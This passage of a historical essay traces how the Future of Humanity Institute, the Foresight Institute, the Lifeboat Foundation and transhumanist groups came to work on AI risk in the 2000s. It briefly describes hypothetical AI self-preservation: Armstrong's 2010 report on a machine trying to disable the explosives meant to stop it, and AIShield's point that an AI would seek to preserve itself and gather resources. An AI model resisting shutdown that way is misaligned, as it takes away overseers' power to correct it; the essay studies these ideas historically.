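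The second report, which covered 2008 to 2010, highlighted 22 journal articles and three books, and gave a total of 34 book chapters. None of the books was about AI. Two were the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement*, and the third was a paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, a 2002 book about how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. The report also listed three events, two about cognitive enhancement and one about governing in uncertain conditions. In 2011, Sotala found that the 22 articles had 59 citations, 39 of them to a single paper on cognitive enhancement.

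The totals for papers and chapters don't show how many were about AI, but the better-known items can be sorted by subject. Rice's chronology is meant to include all the events FHI hosted and the publications that FHI featured or outsiders discussed. FHI's *Archived Papers* adds two technical reports from 2008. Two events from July 2008 also belong on the list, the conference on global catastrophic risks and a one-day policy workshop described in the LessWrong post *link dump future of humanity institute technical reports*.

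The table covers the period from FHI's founding to the end of 2009 and sorts these items by main subject. It includes the three events from the second achievement report, although some may have taken place in 2010.

| Main subject | Publications | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Human enhancement | 3 | 4 |
| Catastrophic risk in general | 4 | 3 |
| Methods for reasoning and deciding | 2 | 3 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1 | 1 |
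| Other subjects | 2 | 1 |
| AI risk in the narrow sense | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

The table covers only a small part of FHI's output and could be missing minor papers on AI. It probably includes any major ones, because FHI chose its featured publications after it had become known for AI and so had good reason to include early work on the subject.

A few of the items dealt partly with AI risk. The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* contains a chapter on it, but Yudkowsky wrote it. AI was one of several topics at the 2008 conference, and it also came up at a workshop on existential risk in autumn 2007. In "What is a Singleton?" (2006), Bostrom discussed a world in which one agent makes all the highest-level decisions. That agent could be a superintelligence that nobody could stop, but it could also be a world government.

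### Research on risk in general

Most of FHI's work on catastrophes was about how to estimate very small probabilities. "Probing the Improbable" (2009), by Hillerbrand, Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that when experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a mistake in their argument can be much larger than the probability they calculated.

Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the experts' argument is sound. The probability of the disaster is then:

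P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The experts' calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose they put it at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is wrong. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, about 1,000 times the risk the experts reported. Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg applied this reasoning to the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, and found weaknesses in earlier safety studies.

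The same reasoning applies to anyone who claims to have shown that an AI catastrophe is almost impossible. It complements Yudkowsky's point that no well-tested theory puts an upper limit on the danger from AI, because it means even a good theory would leave some doubt. But it gives no reason to think AI is more dangerous than anything else.

"How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?" (2005), by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, has even less to do with AI. The Earth's survival for billions of years is weaker evidence than it seems that planet-destroying events are rare, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put an upper limit on the risk. Their method works for natural dangers that have existed for a very long time, so it can't put an upper limit on the risk from machines that haven't been built yet.

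This research helped people who worried about AI by making existential risk a more respectable academic subject. Sandberg says that FHI pioneered the systematic study of such risks, and the papers partly support this claim. But studying risk in general does not make a group an AI risk organization.

### The whole brain emulation roadmap

The item closest to AI is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008 after a two-day workshop in May 2007. Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer. Technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections. Software would turn the scans into a model of how each part behaves, and a powerful computer would run the model. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think and act as the original person would have. The roadmap sets out what each step would require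 and which technologies were still missing.

Emulation bears on AI risk because an emulation would be a machine with human-level intelligence. On a fast enough computer, it could think much faster than a person. Its owners could make thousands of copies and set them to work on designing better minds, which might begin Good's intelligence explosion. An emulation might be safer than other kinds of AI, because it would start with the values of the person whose brain had been scanned, so nobody would have to write a goal system from scratch. But what engineers learned from brain scans might help them build a machine that worked like a brain without having human values.

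Sandberg and Bostrom wrote mainly about whether emulation was possible and what it would take. Sandberg's interest came from transhumanism, and Ough explains that he saw uploading a mind to a computer as perhaps the best long-term answer to death. The roadmap is research on one route to superhuman machines. It would help someone predict when such machines might arrive, but it is not a study of how to control them.

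### What Sandberg's final report says about AI

Sandberg writes that by around 2010, FHI's members had discussed existential risk from AI for many years and it was among the risks that concerned them most, but it "wasn't yet a core part of our academic research".

The two statements are compatible, because the first is about what people at FHI thought and the second is about what they published. The second deserves more trust, because Sandberg had nothing to gain by saying that FHI's work on AI started late. He warns that his account is not unbiased, and he had reason to make that work look as old as possible, since it became the institute's greatest success. As evidence that the concern was old, he cites a page from an older part of Bostrom's personal website. That supports the claim about Bostrom, but it does not show that FHI had a line of research on AI.

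Other sources from the time also support the claim about concern. The programme for the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* listed Bostrom as an expert on the ethics of human enhancement and of emerging technologies such as AI and nanotechnology. In 2009 the website Edge asked a group of thinkers what would change everything. Bostrom (2009) named machines that could outthink people, in a short essay called *Superintelligence*, a title he later reused for his book. He evidently considered this one of the most important subjects in the world, but he and his staff had published little research on it since the institute opened.

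### The turn to AI from 2009 to 2012

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. Sandberg recalls that this chapter soon grew unmanageable because the problem of self-improving machines was much larger than Bostrom had expected. It eventually replaced the rest of the book and became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. Around 2010 FHI's research on cognitive enhancement was also ending. Its researchers had decided that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and catastrophic risks.

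Stuart Armstrong's "Utility indifference" (2010) was the first FHI technical report directly about controlling an AI. Armstrong imagined a guard ready to blow up an AI if it turned against people. An intelligent machine would try to disable the explosives first. Armstrong suggested adjusting its goals so that it would neither gain nor lose from an explosion, and would have no reason to prevent one. This is a version of a problem Yudkowsky had worked on in 2001, how to make an AI's goals correctable.

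FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Bostrom's early manuscript circulated there. The speakers included Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, and Moshe Looks, whom Jaan Tallinn described as the lead developer of AGI at Google (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). According to Sandberg, FHI began moving towards AI as a main subject with this conference.

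FHI then began to hire people for the work. According to Sandberg, Armstrong became a technical AI safety researcher there in 2011, and Daniel Dewey followed in 2012. Armstrong's 2010 report shows that some of the research began before FHI had a post for it. At about the same time, Martin's school gave FHI a further £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 to study the long-term effects of future technology.

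Ough places the change slightly later, in the early 2010s, and gives a different reason. Interest in AI was recovering after a long quiet period, he writes, and advances in machine learning led FHI's staff, Bostrom in particular, to spend more time on the risks of AI. Ough interviewed both Bostrom and Sandberg, but he also quotes Sandberg's final report, so his account is only partly independent. Sandberg's explanation fits the dates better, because Bostrom had already been writing for about three years when the machine learning result that attracted most attention, a large improvement in image recognition, came in the autumn of 2012. In both accounts, FHI focused on enhancement before AI.

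FHI became famous in the years after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and it grew to about 40 staff. Its largest team studied AI governance. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy, and says it once took 308 emails to get a small grant paid into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Rice's chronology also mentions a 2023 controversy about Bostrom, which can't explain a hiring freeze that began in 2020.

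### Programme or occasional work?

FHI's purpose in the 2000s was much wider than AI risk, and it spent more of its early effort on human enhancement than on any other subject. It is harder to decide whether its work on AI risk was a programme or only occasional.

The case for calling FHI's early AI work a "programme" depends mostly on Bostrom. He had a salary and chose FHI's direction, and he had believed since before it opened that superintelligence might decide humanity's future. Catastrophic risk, including risk from AI, was one of FHI's official programmes. FHI's staff organized discussions of AI in 2007 and 2008 and produced the brain emulation roadmap. In such a small institute, even a fifth of the director's time would have been a noticeable share of all the research. Bostrom's chapter also grew into a book quickly, which suggests that he had been thinking about the subject all along.

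Judging by its publications, FHI worked on AI risk only occasionally in this period. None of the 12 publications in the table is mainly about AI risk in the narrow sense. An employee of the Singularity Institute wrote the only substantial text on the subject in FHI's main book about catastrophes. FHI hired nobody to study AI safety until 2011, and Bostrom published his paper on the ethics of superintelligence two years before FHI opened.

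Judged by hours and output, FHI worked on AI risk occasionally from 2005 to 2008. The year 2009 is borderline, because Bostrom had started his book but had not yet published anything from it. The work qualified as a programme in 2010 or 2011, with Armstrong's report, the first AI conference and the first safety post. A record of how Bostrom divided his time before 2009 could change this assessment, since for part of that period he was one of only four or five researchers there.

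## The Foresight Institute and the nanotechnology groups

The Foresight Institute is 14 years older than the Singularity Institute. Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded it in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the book that introduced nanotechnology to the public. It focused on molecular nanotechnology, which it later defined as the ability to program matter with molecular precision and make products of any size that way.

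Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would follow a program to put molecules together. An assembler could build almost anything, including another assembler, so their number could double repeatedly. That might make goods very cheap, but it might also lead to "gray goo", a disaster in which assemblers that can feed on ordinary matter escape and multiply until they destroy life on Earth. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's warning that artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

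### Why nanotechnologists thought about AI

*Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, partly because Drexler expected computers to do much of the work of designing products with billions of molecular parts, which would be too complicated for human engineers to design. Assemblers could in turn build faster computers, so each technology would speed up the other.

Drexler also considered AI a danger in its own right, naming thinking machines alongside replicating assemblers as threats to people and to life on Earth. He pointed out that a government with both would no longer need its citizens' labour and might decide to do without them. But he hoped that automated design would help people build defences against runaway assemblers.

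Others at Foresight's meetings made the same connection. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a Foresight conference, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that assemblers and "artificial general intelligence" would change warfare far more than American military planners expected. He was writing about what states might do with such machines, which is AI risk in the broad sense, whereas Drexler's warning was partly about the machines themselves. Foresight's members had therefore heard of AI risk long before 2000, but the institute's organized safety work was about assemblers.

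### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999, Foresight and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a research body it had helped create, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California, on how to develop nanotechnology safely. The participants, who included Drexler, Peterson, Bennett and Merkle, drafted the Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology. After several rounds of revision, Foresight published the guidelines for open comment in 2000.

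The Foresight Institute's guidelines were meant to stop assemblers from copying themselves outside a controlled setting. One recommendation was to make a device depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. A device could also need a broadcast signal to copy itself, or shut down after a set date. The institute also recommended that replicating systems keep a record of what they had made.

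Another rule dealt with mutation. If a device copies its blueprint with a small error, the new device may still work but behave differently, and over many generations such errors could produce something its designers never intended. The guidelines called for developers to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it and make the copy useless.

Foresight took its approach to enforcement from the rules on recombinant DNA that biologists adopted in the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories had followed voluntarily. It wanted nanotechnology companies to regulate themselves in the same way, with cheaper insurance for those that complied and restricted access to the technology for those that didn't. Bill Joy suggested an insurance requirement at a Foresight session in May 2000, a month after his *Wired* article called for giving up the most dangerous technologies.

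The participants' caution about government was mostly practical. They declined to endorse a treaty because a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it. But they wrote that the guidelines should eventually become specific enough to form the basis of enforceable law, perhaps with random inspections and heavy penalties.

Foresight kept working on the guidelines through the decade. The October 2004 version described factory-like designs in which a single machine, removed from the system, would be as harmless as a light bulb taken out of its socket. A Foresight associate presented the sixth version to a meeting held by a US Senate committee, as the institute reported in *Foresight nanotech R&D guidelines new version released*. Foresight also spent years helping the International Organization for Standardization define nanotechnology terms, a process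 it called "glacial" in *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*.

This was a programme of work on the risks of a new technology. None of the rules in the 2000 guidelines was about AI, even though Drexler had expected AI to design the devices the guidelines covered.

### The Singularity Institute's guidelines

On 14 June 2001, a day before the finished version of *Creating Friendly AI*, the Singularity Institute published its own "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI". The name suggests that Yudkowsky was following Foresight's example. He discussed the earlier guidelines in *Creating Friendly AI* and was active in Foresight's circle at the time.

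The two documents had a similar form. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) refers to at least seven numbered design recommendations in the Singularity Institute's guidelines. One was that developers should build an AI that models the process that led to its creation, including what its programmers intended. Like Foresight, the Institute was telling developers which safety features to build into a technology that did not yet exist.

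But Yudkowsky rejected Foresight's plans for enforcement. He cited the rule about encrypted blueprints as a requirement that an inspector could check fairly easily. An inspector might also be able to check some parts of a Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky saw no way to verify that programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their motives to the machine. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring well-organized code. People who didn't understand the idea would write code that looked right but wasn't. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole.

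The two technologies also needed opposite kinds of protection. Foresight discouraged mutation and evolution because an assembler is safer if it can never change. Its design rules would have been little help in making a self-improving AI Friendly, since such an AI has to change. The Singularity Institute probably borrowed the form of its guidelines from Foresight, but it had to develop the content itself.

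Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute was wrong to reject regulation. He expected rich companies and governments to own the most powerful AIs and give them values that served their owners. They could interpret the guidelines however they liked, because words such as "good" and "mistaken" were not strictly defined. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation and an agency to monitor AI development. His objection applies less to Foresight, which also began with voluntary rules but planned for laws and inspections later.

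### The Gatherings of 2000 and 2001

Foresight held regular meetings, called Gatherings, for its supporters. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky rushed out version 2.0a of "Coding a Transhuman AI" on 18 May 2000 to have it ready for one of them. He and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute ten weeks later. He still wanted to build a superhuman machine quickly, so the paper is evidence that Foresight gave him an audience for his ideas about AI, but not that the Gathering was concerned with AI risk.

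The next spring, the Singularity Institute began circulating a preliminary version of *Creating Friendly AI*, a paper on safety, and Yudkowsky announced it on Foresight's news site in a notice titled *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*. He hoped to discuss the paper at that weekend's Gathering, and claimed that it had moved the subject from "pure speculation" to "technical speculation". Foresight's supporters were therefore among the first to hear about the proposal.

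The notice called Yudkowsky a Senior Associate of Foresight, which meant that he had pledged regular donations, not that Foresight employed him. Foresight publicized the paper and offered a place to discuss it, while the Singularity Institute paid for the research. Foresight's part counts as occasional work on the three-grade scale.

### Hall's machine ethics

J. Storrs Hall's work is a stronger reason to count Foresight as an AI risk organization. Hall is a computer scientist who became a research fellow of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in 1998. In 2000 he published an essay online, "Ethics for Machines", which Foresight's discussion server hosted. When Yudkowsky listed web pages specifically about Friendly AI in 2001, he named only Hall's essay and a criticism of it by the AI developer Peter Voss.

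Hall argued that people should give intelligent machines a conscience, because machines would make more and more decisions that affect people. He didn't think a few fixed rules, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, would be enough. He thought morality evolves in societies because cooperation is useful. Groups whose members keep their promises do better than groups whose members cheat each other, so rules that support cooperation spread.

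An intelligent machine that lived and traded with others would have the same reasons to cooperate. It would also lack some of the instincts for aggression and self-deception that evolution gave humans. Hall therefore hoped that machines could become morally better than people. He developed these ideas in his 2007 book *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine*.

Hall's hope is close to the belief that Yudkowsky had recently abandoned, that greater intelligence brings greater morality. But Hall gave a reason for it, and he still thought that people had to build the conscience. Yudkowsky agreed that a machine would not be selfish just because humans are, but he applied the same reasoning to kindness. He wrote that complicated human traits, which are the product of a long evolution, would no more appear in a program by themselves than pizza would start growing on palm trees. Even a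 machine that understood why humans cooperate might not care about anyone.

Much of the disagreement depends on how many powerful machines there are and how quickly they improve. If thousands of machines have similar abilities and need one another, a machine that cheats will lose partners, and Hall's argument has some force. But a machine far more capable than everyone else can take what it wants without anyone's trust. Hall expected machines to become part of the wider economy more gradually. Yudkowsky thought the change could be much faster, and he doubted that a society of AIs would be any safer than a single one. If he was right about the speed, a machine would stop benefiting from cooperation just when people most needed it to be good.

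Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists seven works on the ethics or consequences of advanced AI from 2000 to 2008, counting two versions of one paper once. He wrote the essay in 2000 and published the other six between 2006 and 2008. They include "Self-improving AI: An Analysis" and "Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?" In December 2007 he spoke about machine conscience to a strategy group that advised the head of the US Navy. His work compares well with FHI's output on AI in the same years.

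But Hall also published two papers on his own designs for general AI, and his books and papers on machine ethics did not come from a Foresight programme. His fellowship was at a nanotechnology institute that had no evident plan to study AI, and the communication prize Foresight gave him in 2006 was for *Nanofuture*, his book on nanotechnology. Hall's writing shows that someone close to Foresight was interested in AI risk, just as Bostrom's 2003 paper shows that he was interested in it before he founded FHI. But Hall's writing doesn't show that Foresight had assigned anyone to the subject.

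### The narrower name and Hall's presidency

In May 2005, just before Hall's most productive years on AI, Foresight changed its name to the Foresight Nanotech Institute, making nanotechnology its public identity for the next four years. It had good reason to concentrate on its main subject, because the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley had argued in 2003 that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible, and most American government funding for nanotechnology was going to materials science and very small devices instead of assemblers.

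Foresight widened its agenda when it made Hall its president on 11 February 2009. In *Nanotechnology Public Interest Group Appoints Dr. J. Storrs Hall President* (2009), Peterson said Hall's expertise would allow the institute to cover "a wider variety of coming technologies". The announcement described Foresight's mission as promoting the benefits and helping to avoid the dangers of "nanotechnology, AI, biotech, and similar life-changing developments". The announcement already used the organization's old name, the Foresight Institute, which Foresight formally took back in June.

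Hall now spoke regularly about AI as an official, and possibly paid, representative of Foresight. A month after his appointment he debated the future of intelligent machines at a workshop on general AI. In January 2010 he gave a talk called "Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI" at Foresight's conference, whose theme was how molecular manufacturing and general AI could help each other. This suggests that the new agenda was at least as much about building AI as about its dangers.

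The announcement mentioned no AI programme and no other staff to run one. Hall was president only until 2010, which was too short a time to establish a continuing line of work. There is no sign that Foresight paid anyone to work regularly on AI risk before 2009. Its work on AI risk was therefore occasional throughout the decade, although 2009 came closer to a programme than earlier years. Foresight now names AI for science and safety among its main fields and makes grants for AI safety research, but both began well after the 2000s.

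### The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study the effects of molecular manufacturing and persuade people to prepare for it. Unlike Foresight, which both promoted nanotechnology and tried to make it safe, the center was mainly concerned with the consequences.

Its founders worried less about gray goo than about what people would do with factories that worked as intended. Countries might start an arms race if they could make new weapons quickly and cheaply. The economy might collapse if almost anyone could manufacture almost anything. The National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) cites Phoenix and Treder on this economic risk. These dangers could arise even if every assembler followed the Foresight Guidelines.

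Like the Singularity Institute, the center was a very small charity that worked on the dangers of a technology nobody had yet built. Its work on the risks of nanotechnology counts as dedicated by the standard used for AI. The Singularity Institute was therefore unusual in the 2000s for choosing AI, not for being a whole organization devoted to a speculative danger.

The center did some occasional work on AI. In 2006 its task force produced a collection of essays about the effects of molecular manufacturing, including "Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?" by Hall, an outside contributor. But AI was a side issue for the center, whose main concern was manufacturing.

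## The Lifeboat Foundation and the transhumanist associations

Eric Klien, an online dating entrepreneur, founded the Lifeboat Foundation in Nevada in 2002. It tried to cover every danger, from runaway nanotechnology to the death of the Sun, while the Singularity Institute and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology each worked on one.

Klien seems to have begun with the idea of getting some people off the Earth before a disaster. One donor who joined in January 2003 wrote that he was glad the foundation was "planning our rescue". *lifeboat foundation overstating nanotech dangers*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's news site, introduced the foundation as Klien's latest project after the defunct Atlantis Project, a plan for a floating city. Patrick Salsbury, a Foresight supporter who submitted the notice, liked the proposed "space arks" but found the foundation's website alarmist. The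 website's list of common questions called gray goo "inevitable", so Klien's early warnings were mostly about nanotechnology.

By 2006 the foundation had a wider aim. The novelist Robert J. Sawyer joined its advisory board that March, and his *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006) quotes its purpose as making sure that humanity adopts "genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics safely". By October the foundation had changed "robotics" to "robotics/AI". This may only have been a clarification, because the foundation was following a scheme by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who already counted advanced AI as part of robotics.

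Klien's aims differed from the mission statement. In a guest post on a political blog in August 2007, he described faith in science as a religion that would soon be able to destroy everyone. He said he had built the foundation around a "Trojan Horse meme", using language that would appeal to admirers of science, so that he could raise enough money to save "at least SOME people". He was apparently still thinking mainly about refuges, while many of his supporters thought they were helping to make new technology safe.

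### A shield for every danger

The Lifeboat Foundation thought dangerous technologies could rarely be slowed down, so it wanted to speed up the development of defenses against them. It also supported giving up dangerous knowledge where feasible, and objected when the US government published the genome of the 1918 flu virus online.

The Lifeboat Foundation divided its work into "shields", meant to prevent a disaster, and "preservers", meant to help civilization survive one. In August 2006 it launched BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, and announced 11 more programmes for later, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). Philippe van Nedervelde, its chief evangelist, said that governments and corporations "only think short term" and had left a gap for the foundation to fill.

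A Lifeboat Foundation brochure from about this time or a little later describes 23 programmes. Six were current, covering asteroids, biological weapons, attacks on the internet, nanotechnology, surveillance of terrorists, and colonies in space. Twelve were for the future and five for the long range, including AlienShield. The brochure doesn't estimate how likely each danger was or explain how a small charity would divide its effort among them.

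### The board and the money

The foundation was best known for its scientific advisory board. According to Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*, the board had 221 members by October 2006, including three Nobel Prize winners: the physicist Frank Wilczek, the economist Clive Granger and the writer Wole Soyinka. The foundation later expanded its boards to more than 3,000 people. Advisers worked elsewhere and chose how much time to give the foundation.

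Despite this list of names, the Lifeboat Foundation had little money. By the end of 2011 it had raised a little over $500,000 in total. The Singularity Institute raised that much in 2007 alone, according to an early 2008 post in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Safeguarding Humanity*. Lifeboat spent most of its money on supporting conferences and publishing papers.

There is no sign that the Lifeboat Foundation paid a researcher in the 2000s. It had a president, an evangelist, a fundraising director and a director of long-term strategy, but people can hold such titles without being paid. One supporter who joined in 2006 gave a volunteer free room and board for 11 months. In 2026 the foundation was advertising for a supervisor whose duties ranged from financial paperwork to keeping the headquarters clean, which suggests that it had remained very small.

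The Lifeboat Foundation's donor list suggests that little of its money was for AI. Kurzweil and Jaan Tallinn each gave a little over $10,000 in total. Two other large donors gave $2,000 and $1,000 to its AIShield Fund. Both joined in 2008, but these gifts are undated and may have come later.

### When AIShield began

AIShield, the foundation's AI programme, probably started as an entry on a list of plans. In October 2006 Wikipedia's article reported that programmes on AI, particle accelerators and emergency communications were still "in the works". The Lifeboat Foundation brochure calls the AI programme UFAI-Shield and puts it last among the future programmes. The whole entry reads "To protect against unfriendly AI (Artificial Intelligence)".

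The programme had probably been promoted and renamed by February 2008. That month Cobb (2008), the host of a podcast called *The Future And You*, discussed the recommendations a foundation was drawing up against various risks. He was very likely talking about Lifeboat, because his list has almost the same wording as its programmes. The list begins with unfriendly AI, asteroid strikes and bioweapons, which matches the alphabetical order of AIShield, AsteroidShield and BioShield. AI may therefore have come first only because of the programme's new name, since the old one would have put it near the end.

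AIShield therefore most likely appeared between late 2006 and early 2008, but what its page contained then is harder to establish. The current text lists Joscha Bach, Daniel Berleant and Alexey Potapov among its authors, refers to the Singularity Institute by its later name, MIRI, and mentions Elon Musk's concern about AI, which became widely known in 2014. Only the statement of purpose can be traced to the 2000s with much confidence, since it repeats the line in the brochure. Some of the remaining text could be just as old, but it is weak evidence of what the foundation had worked out by 2009.

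### What the AIShield text recommends

*Lifeboat Foundation AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, describes three ways in which a general AI could do harm. Its makers could give it malevolent goals. If they gave it human emotions, it could turn against people as some humans do. It could also do great harm while pursuing a goal that looked good, such as eradicating malaria, which it might do by eradicating all mammals. Whatever its main goal was, it would also have reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it succeed.

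The authors also describe slower dangers from machines that do exactly what people ask. Robots might be such good company that people stopped needing one another, or they might mine and farm so efficiently that they ruined the environment. If nobody had to work, humanity might gradually lose its abilities. The authors have no solution to most of these problems and call for debate.

Their main remedy is Friendly AI, the proposal Yudkowsky had developed at the Singularity Institute. The text's motto is "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI", and they add that such a machine should have empathy, so that it would "feel our pain and share our hopes". AI fits awkwardly into a scheme of shields because, unlike a vaccine, which is different from the virus it protects against, the defence here is the dangerous technology itself, built more carefully.

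The text also considers what to do if the first general AI isn't Friendly, which it calls likely because self-awareness might arise in a computer system by accident. It recommends giving such machines equal rights and checking advanced AIs regularly for signs of awareness. It also suggests treating farm animals better, to set the machines a good example.

This advice conflicts with the rest of the page. A machine will return a favour or follow a good example only if it has motives something like a human's. But the page also says that human emotions are products of evolution and would be very unlikely to appear in an AI. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2001 about machines that were supposed to become kind by themselves. The page also contradicts itself about priorities. One passage calls unintended consequences the most important risk and says too little research has been done on it,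 while another says the main effort should go into stopping people from building malevolent machines on purpose. These conflicts probably arose because several people added to the page at different times.

The text is a reasonable popular introduction to the danger. It contains no design for a Friendly AI and no test of whether empathy or equal rights would make a machine safer.

### Research or publicity

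The foundation did try to commission research on nanotechnology. Its *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fundraiser for a study by Robert Freitas that could answer whether tiny machines can build diamond structures reliably at ordinary temperatures. Freitas had preliminary evidence that they cannot. If he was right, assemblers small enough to spread unnoticed might not be able to destroy the biosphere.

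The Lifeboat Foundation launched an "Interactive Friendly AI" project in April 2015, complaining that most research on Friendly AI "just produces papers" (Lifeboat Foundation 2015). According to *AIShield Fund*, the fund now supports this project, a chatbot meant to explain the benefits and risks of AI and help researchers make AI friendly. AIShield had nothing similar in the 2000s, and the 2015 project is not evidence about that decade.

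There is still a case for the foundation, which told the public that AI might cause human extinction when few organizations did. Its brochure quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk and lists "non-friendly superintelligence" first among the possible causes. The foundation also put AI researchers in touch with people who worked on asteroids, disease and nuclear weapons. It may have helped bring AI risk to the US Navy's attention as well. A donor who joined in October 2007 gave $500 towards a meeting of a naval strategy group, perhaps the one Hall addressed on machine conscience that December.

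Critics thought the foundation offered famous names in place of work. Sonia Arrison, a writer who sat on its board, described it in 2010 as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". A harsher critic could find no activity by the boards beyond occasional arguments on a mailing list. Some of those arguments had little to do with extinction. In one, Goertzel doubted that modern capitalist democracy could last much longer, and the novelist David Brin answered with a long defence of reading Karl Marx.

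An anecdote on the foundation's own blog supports the critics. A new board member described trying to interest an acquaintance in its work, but she was put off by the long beard of Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing associated with the foundation. The board member then listed prominent members and their credentials. He knew that a title can't prove an idea, but decided that he was "no longer ashamed" to persuade people this way. The list could make people more willing to hear about the subject, but it didn't show that anyone on it had done research for the foundation.

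Lifeboat worked on AI risk only occasionally, and its work was closer to publicity than FHI's or Foresight's was. AI was one of its 23 concerns, and the only output of its AI programme that can be dated to the 2000s is a sentence in a brochure.

### Tax status

Sources conflict over whether the foundation is a tax-exempt charity. Wikipedia described it in 2006 as exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which allows donors to deduct their gifts. Many years later, Protos' *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?* reported that the foundation had lost this status automatically, as American charities do when they fail to file returns for three consecutive years, and had continued to ask for donations as a 501(c)(3) organization for more than a year. But Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an online directory entry, lists it as exempt, with a ruling date of August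 2024.

All three can be right if the tax authority revoked the exemption and then granted a new one in 2024. An exemption that had never lapsed would probably have a ruling date of 2006 or earlier. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* raises a more serious question about missing cryptocurrency donations, but these were made after the 2000s. During that decade, the foundation was probably a legitimate but very small charity.

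### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to make transhumanism a serious intellectual movement. It had even less money than the institutes its members went on to start. According to a Lifeboat Foundation post, the association's income for 2007 was $50,000, about a tenth of the Singularity Institute's. That would hardly have paid for one full-time researcher, even if the association had spent nothing on its chapters and conferences.

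The association's main contribution was to publish Bostrom's work. In 2002 its journal carried his paper on existential risks, in which he named a badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of human extinction. Its *Transhumanist FAQ* included a question about whether superintelligent machines would threaten people who had not enhanced themselves. The association was therefore publishing on AI risk in the narrow sense before FHI existed, and its readers were some of the people most likely to take the idea seriously.

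But Bostrom earned his living as a university philosopher, and the association did not employ anyone to continue the research. Its declaration of principles mentioned artificial minds, alongside humans and animals, as beings whose well-being would matter. The association spent most of its effort defending people's right to enhance themselves. It worked on AI risk occasionally, though the 2002 paper had more influence than anything in Lifeboat's AIShield.

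### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

In 2004 Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in Connecticut to bring similar ideas to academics and policymakers. It took over the association's journal and appointed fellows who wrote about longer lives, human enhancement and the rights of possible future persons, including machines.

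In November 2008 the institute also held a one-day seminar in Mountain View, California, on global catastrophic risks and how civilization might survive them. AI was only one part of that subject, as it had been at FHI's conference in Oxford four months earlier.

The institute's fellows mostly had jobs elsewhere, and Hughes worked at Trinity College in Hartford. Nothing suggests that the institute paid anyone to study AI risk, so its work also counts as occasional. This grade is less certain than Lifeboat's, because the institute had a lasting interest in catastrophic risk and even one part-time researcher whose duties included AI would raise the grade to programme.

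## AI researchers, machine ethicists and robot arms control

The Singularity Institute, FHI and the Lifeboat Foundation all had close ties to transhumanism. Some mainstream AI researchers, whose professional society was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also studied what their machines might do to people. They usually focused on nearer dangers than Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, but in 2008 AAAI began to examine whether people could lose control of intelligent machines.

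### The AAAI panel on long-term futures

That year AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Under AAAI's published terms of reference, the panel was to consider machines that might match or surpass human intelligence and review concerns that people could lose control of them. It was also to ask whether AI research needed guidelines and whether policies should limit what autonomous systems do. The terms cited Good's writing on the intelligence explosion.

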